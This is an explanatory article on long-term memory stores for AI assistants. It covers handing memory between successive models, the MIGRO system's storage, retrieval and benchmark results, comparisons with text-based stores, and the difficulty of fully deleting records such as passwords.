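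The finance company would do better to write its own questions, because Goyal and Ray's exact percentages probably don't apply to it. Their two models each have fewer than 10 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Every history fit easily within both models' contexts. The random codes may have made the notes look worse than they would in ordinary use, since a summary is more likely to drop a meaningless string of characters than the day the rent is due. But the test included no preferences or other matters of judgement, which are harder to record and score.

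The company can test the inherited notes with questions whose answers are known from old conversations. Some should be about conditions and changes, such as whether the rent is still due on the 3rd after the lease ends. It should ask the new model each question three times, once with the inherited notes, once with notes the new model has written from the same conversations, and once with the relevant part of the original conversation. If the model succeeds only with the original, both sets of notes are missing something. If it succeeds with the original and its own notes but fails with the inherited ones, the company should rebuild the inherited notes while it still has the conversations.

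## A memory store that keeps the original records

Goyal and Ray found that most missing facts had been lost when a model wrote the notes. They conclude that future models should be able to read a store, check its sources and rebuild it. MIGRO, a memory system released in November 2026, goes further and uses the original messages as the memory. It keeps an exact copy of the history, organises it approximately, and lets the program select what to retrieve only when a question arrives.

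### Why the latest value is not enough

*MIGRO* gives the example of a budget that changes each time the model is replaced. Model A records a budget of 17 as version 1. Model B replaces A and records 18 as version 2, then model C replaces B and records 19 as version 3. Each model adds a record without changing the earlier ones. If the company later goes back to model A, the store can still supply both the current budget, 19, and the first one, 17.

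Some memory systems would keep only the 19. Mem0, for example, can overwrite an old fact when a new one conflicts with it. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about them. Mem0 answered 67.4% of the questions correctly under its usual rules and 69.4% when the researchers stopped it from changing or deleting facts.

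The first proposition in *MIGRO* explains why no later model can make up for the overwriting. Suppose one project's budget went from 17 to 18 to 19 and another's went from 12 to 18 to 19. If both stores keep only the 19, they are identical. A model asked for the first budget gets the same question and the same memory for both projects, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the model would be equally likely to answer 17 for both projects, when it should always answer 17 for one and never for the other.

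In general, if two histories leave a store with the same contents, and some question has a different answer for each history, no model can guarantee the right answer for both. An appendix gives a minimum size for the store. A history of N independent yes-or-no facts can take 2ᴺ forms, so a store that must answer a question about any of the facts needs at least N bits. Once someone has asked about a particular fact, the answer needs only one bit.

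The proposition does not show that anyone will ask about the 17, and a company might reasonably decide that nobody will. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that a model will find the right record or understand it. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of about a million tokens, MIGRO scored 67 out of 100 on extracting information, but 40 on resolving contradictions and 37 on putting events in order. Questions about successive budgets are more like the contradiction and ordering tasks.

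### How MIGRO stores and finds a message

When a message arrives, the program adds the speaker and date if it has them. It then splits the text into word pieces with a fixed tokenizer and saves their ID numbers in order as the exact record. A separate encoder computes an embedding of 384 numbers, which serves as the record's address in searches. To save space, the program stores the address as a shared anchor plus a small correction, both rounded.

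The language model in use at the time plays only a small role. It reads the new message with up to four recent ones from the same session, and the program links the new message to the earlier one that produced the most similar activations.

Rounding the addresses doesn't change which records the program retrieves if the errors are small enough. Suppose the program retrieves the two best matches for a question, and the second-best record scores 0.80 and the third 0.70. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.04, the second still scores at least 0.76 and the third at most 0.74, so the program retrieves the same two. In the developers' tests, this way of storing addresses cut their size from 9.0 MB to 0.8 MB and lowered the LoCoMo score from 54.7 to 54.2. Leaving out the corrections lowered the score further, to 51.7.

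When someone asks a question, the program finds up to 64 candidate records, and a small ranking model scores each one for relevance. The program then picks up to 16 records, one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

s − 0.35m

where s is the record's relevance and m is its greatest similarity to any record already chosen. Suppose the program has already picked the message that set the budget at 19. A message repeating that figure, with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, gets 0.485. A message explaining the increase, with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2, gets 0.53, so the program picks the explanation. It can also add linked messages, up to a total of 2,000 word pieces.

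### Converting word pieces for a new model

The saved ID numbers belong to MIGRO's own tokenizer, and a new model has a different vocabulary. The program could turn the numbers back into text and let the new model's tokenizer split it again. MIGRO instead builds embeddings that it feeds directly into the new model:

1. It looks up an embedding for each stored piece in a fixed table.
2. It uses these embeddings to propose up to eight likely interpretations of each piece, with a weight for each.
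3. It joins pieces that belong to the same word. If the store splits "landlord" into "land" and "lord", converting them separately might suggest fields and noblemen.
4. It splits the resulting words with the new model's tokenizer and averages the new model's embeddings for them, according to the weights.

Joining the pieces helps some models more than others. Without this step, the LoCoMo score fell from 54.21 to 53.41 on Qwen3-4B, from 49.73 to 48.05 on Phi-3-mini, and from 45.48 to 39.98 on Mistral-7B.

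### Compressing the store and handing it over

For long-term storage, MIGRO can compress the text with a language model, Qwen3-4B. The model predicts each word piece from the ones before it, and a piece with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes about one bit and 1/1,024 about ten. MIGRO decompresses the text by running the same model to reproduce the predictions. Before accepting a new archive of this kind, MIGRO restores the whole store from it and checks that nothing has changed.

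To hand the store over, the program saves it, restores it and connects the new model through an interface set up for that model. The new model doesn't have to process the old conversations, and it adds new records in the same format.

### Tests with other models

The developers built a store with Qwen3-4B and gave the unchanged store to Phi and Mistral. They compared the results with a full rebuild, in which the new model processed the entire history. They also compared them with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

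| What the model had to work with | Qwen3-4B | Phi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store built by Qwen3-4B | 54.21 | 49.73 | 45.48 |
| Store rebuilt by the new model | – | 49.65 | 45.19 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 47.50 | 37.99 | 41.55 |
| Recent messages only | 26.26 | 24.83 | 24.96 |
| No memory | 18.90 | 30.95 | 19.26 |

The score mostly measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. But 446 of the 1,986 questions are trick questions that a model should decline to answer, so a model that declined everything would score about 22. Declining questions probably explains part of Phi's score of 31 without any memory.

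Neither model scored measurably worse with the inherited store than with a rebuilt one, and the small advantages of inheriting could be chance. The design makes this result likely, because both stores contain the same messages, with addresses from the same encoder, and only the links between messages depend on which model processed them. Removing the links lowered Qwen's score to 50.48, so they are useful, but which model makes them seems to matter little. Similarly, Goyal and Ray's records transferred well because their fixed schema limited how much the writing model could affect them.

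A company could still get worse answers after replacing its model. The same store scored 54 with Qwen but 45 with Mistral, and rebuilding it did not help because Mistral was worse at using it.

In another test, Mistral inherited a store covering the first half of each conversation and then added the second half itself.

| Mistral's memory | Questions about the first half | Questions about the second half | Questions that need both | All questions |
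|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited half only | 53.52 | 6.66 | 29.28 | 36.94 |
| Inherited half, then its own additions | 51.85 | 53.09 | 35.71 | 45.13 |
| Full rebuild | 51.55 | 52.90 | 36.61 | 45.19 |

The mixed store kept 99.9% of the rebuilt store's score. Mem0, which relies on facts extracted by a model, kept 98.9% in the same test (43.89 against 44.37), so this kind of continuity did not require keeping exact records.

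The developers also passed one store through a series of larger models.

| Models, in order | Inherited store | Store built by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, 8B | 55.52 | 55.68 |
| Qwen 4B, 8B, 14B | 60.37 | 60.32 |
| Qwen 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 62.33 | 61.83 |
| Qwen 4B, Ministral 14B | 57.41 | – |
| Qwen 4B, Ministral 14B, Gemma 26B | 66.28 | – |

Larger models made better use of a store that the smallest model had started, which is the main practical argument for keeping the original records. The developers have not finished the matching rebuilds for Ministral and Gemma, so the last two rows do not show whether anything was lost in the handover.

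The system's developers produced all these results using open models with about 4 to 32 billion weights. The paper discloses that they chose the formula for the overall LoCoMo score after running the tests. The abstract's reported 7.3% lead over the strongest competitor comes from a run in which Mem0 scored 50.45. In the paper's main comparison, Mem0 scored 52.12, about two points behind MIGRO.

### The parts that must not change

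MIGRO's store does not depend on the assistant's main model, but it does depend on several other components:

- **The tokenizer.** Without it, the saved ID numbers mean nothing.
- **The embedding table.** The program needs it to convert word pieces for a new model.
- **The encoder and the ranking model.** As with any change of embedding model, replacing the encoder means computing every address again.
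- **The decoding model.** An archive compressed with Qwen3-4B needs that model for decompression.

The components other than Qwen3-4B take up about 297 MB, which many users can share. The developers leave Qwen3-4B out of this figure because they also use it as an assistant. A company that didn't use it as an assistant would need about 8 GB more, at two bytes per weight.

To decompress an archive correctly, the software needs Qwen3-4B's weights and must use the same numerical precision, the same method for one part of the calculation and the same grouping of pages as when it made the archive. If new hardware rounded a number differently, the predictions could change and the decompressed text could be wrong. MIGRO checks for such errors when it creates an archive, but it cannot test hardware that a company buys later.

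Making the archive depend on a model for compression saves little space. In one test, an existing lossless format reduced an archive from 2.38 MB to 0.95 MB, and adding optional model-based compression reduced it to 0.87 MB. A company that wants to read its records in ten years should probably accept the slightly larger file.

Each new model also needs its own interface. Mistral's required calibration on 64 public examples, and Phi's works differently. MIGRO feeds embeddings directly into the model, which requires access to the model's internal input. The finance company rents its model and can send it only text, so it could not use the system as tested.

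### Would ordinary text do as well?

*MIGRO* acknowledges that a program could give the new model ordinary text. The clearest test would supply the same MIGRO-selected passages once as text and once as converted embeddings. The appendices mention a diagnostic check based on answers from the same evidence in text form, but they report no scores for it.

Much of MIGRO's advantage over keyword search seems to come from choosing the right messages, which does not require converting them into embeddings. MIGRO combines a semantic search, a ranking model and links between messages, and a text store could use all of these too. When the developers replaced this selection process with a plain search for the most similar records, Qwen's score fell to 44.82, below its score with keyword search.

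Other studies suggest that a store of original text would work well. Bao and colleagues built a simple system that cuts the original conversation into passages of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest to the question and uses a ranking model to choose 15 of them. It outscored the other memory systems in six of seven comparisons. When the researchers indexed extracted facts instead of the original passages, its score on one benchmark fell from 48.3 to 28.7. *SmartSearch* (2026) reports that a system with a good ranking model lost only 0.9 points on LoCoMo when it used plain text search and no stored embeddings.

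No language model writes anything in Bao and colleagues' store, so changing the model that answers questions already amounts to a handover. The system answered 89.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly with GPT-4o mini and 93.7% with GPT-4.1 mini. These percentages cannot be compared with MIGRO's scores, which mostly measure word overlap.

A text store can also handle the changing budget. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem et al., 2026) describes a store that keeps every document whole, with its date, and never deletes any. If someone asks what the budget was in June, the program searches only documents dated up to then. With GPT-4.1 mini, the store scored 81.5 on LoCoMo, compared with 80.6 when the model received the entire conversation.

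LoCoMo is an easy case for ordinary text because each conversation has only about 24,000 tokens, which fits in many models' contexts. Long or contradictory records are harder. On a test of only 73 questions about an imaginary organisation's changing decisions, a model given the full record scored 17.8, while Mem++ scored 57.6 and an ordinary passage search scored 55.0. The passage search did much better than Mem++ on questions about contradictions.

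Text also takes up little space. At roughly four characters per token, the LoCoMo conversations come to about 1 MB. MIGRO's ten stores for them total 1.1 MB, which its developers emphasise is 99.3% less than Mem0's. MIGRO's advantage over plain text is clearer for very long histories, where it needs about 1.9 MB for a million tokens, less than half the size of the text, although ordinary compression software would shrink the text too.

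Dated text files with a good search program therefore look like the better choice for the finance company. Both the user and any future model can read them. MIGRO might suit a developer that runs its own models and stores very long histories for many users, if a direct test showed that its embeddings work better than text.

### Deleting an exact record

Keeping the budget of 17 may be harmless, but the same rule would keep a medical bill or a password. MIGRO's developers state that they have not implemented deletion.

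The paper does report a score of 72.75 for "Forget" on the benchmark introduced in *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one *MemOps* example, a user asks an assistant to forget a temporary password but keep a related fact. The benchmark tests whether the assistant withholds the password and still gives the other fact when asked. An assistant can pass even if the password remains on the disk, where anyone who copies the files can read it.

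Other developers have neglected the problem too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) finds that designers of existing long-term memory systems have not considered deleting past messages. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), research on forgetting has concentrated on removing information from a model's weights, although an agent's memory is mostly stored outside them.

When a message is deleted, any notes that a model has made from it need deleting too. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets in LoCoMo conversations, deleted the messages that contained them and recovered 70 by searching everything left behind. Such remnants can include backups and database space that the program has marked as free but not overwritten.

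When each item was encrypted under its own key, destroying the deleted message's key still left 67 secrets recoverable, because the notes had their own keys. Ameur and colleagues instead make each note's key depend on the keys for everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying a message's key then makes every note based on that message unreadable, including copies in backups. With this method, no secrets were recoverable in the test.

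This also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the secret. If the user deletes a share p of all messages at random, a note that a model wrote after seeing f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, a note based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, and a note based on four has a 96% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it read four messages at a time.

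Deleting a message is easier in a store of original messages, because it contains fewer hidden copies than a store full of summaries. MIGRO would still need changes to delete a message reliably. An attacker can recover much of a text from its embedding, so MIGRO would also have to remove the message's address and any shared anchor based on it. In an archive compressed with Qwen3-4B, decoding the later text on a page requires the earlier text, so MIGRO would have to compress the rest of the page again.

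With a plain text store, the finance company could use a separate key to encrypt each message and its embedding, then destroy that key when the user asks for the message to be deleted. It would also have to find every other message that contains the same information. If the user gave a door code twice, deleting one message would leave the code in the other.
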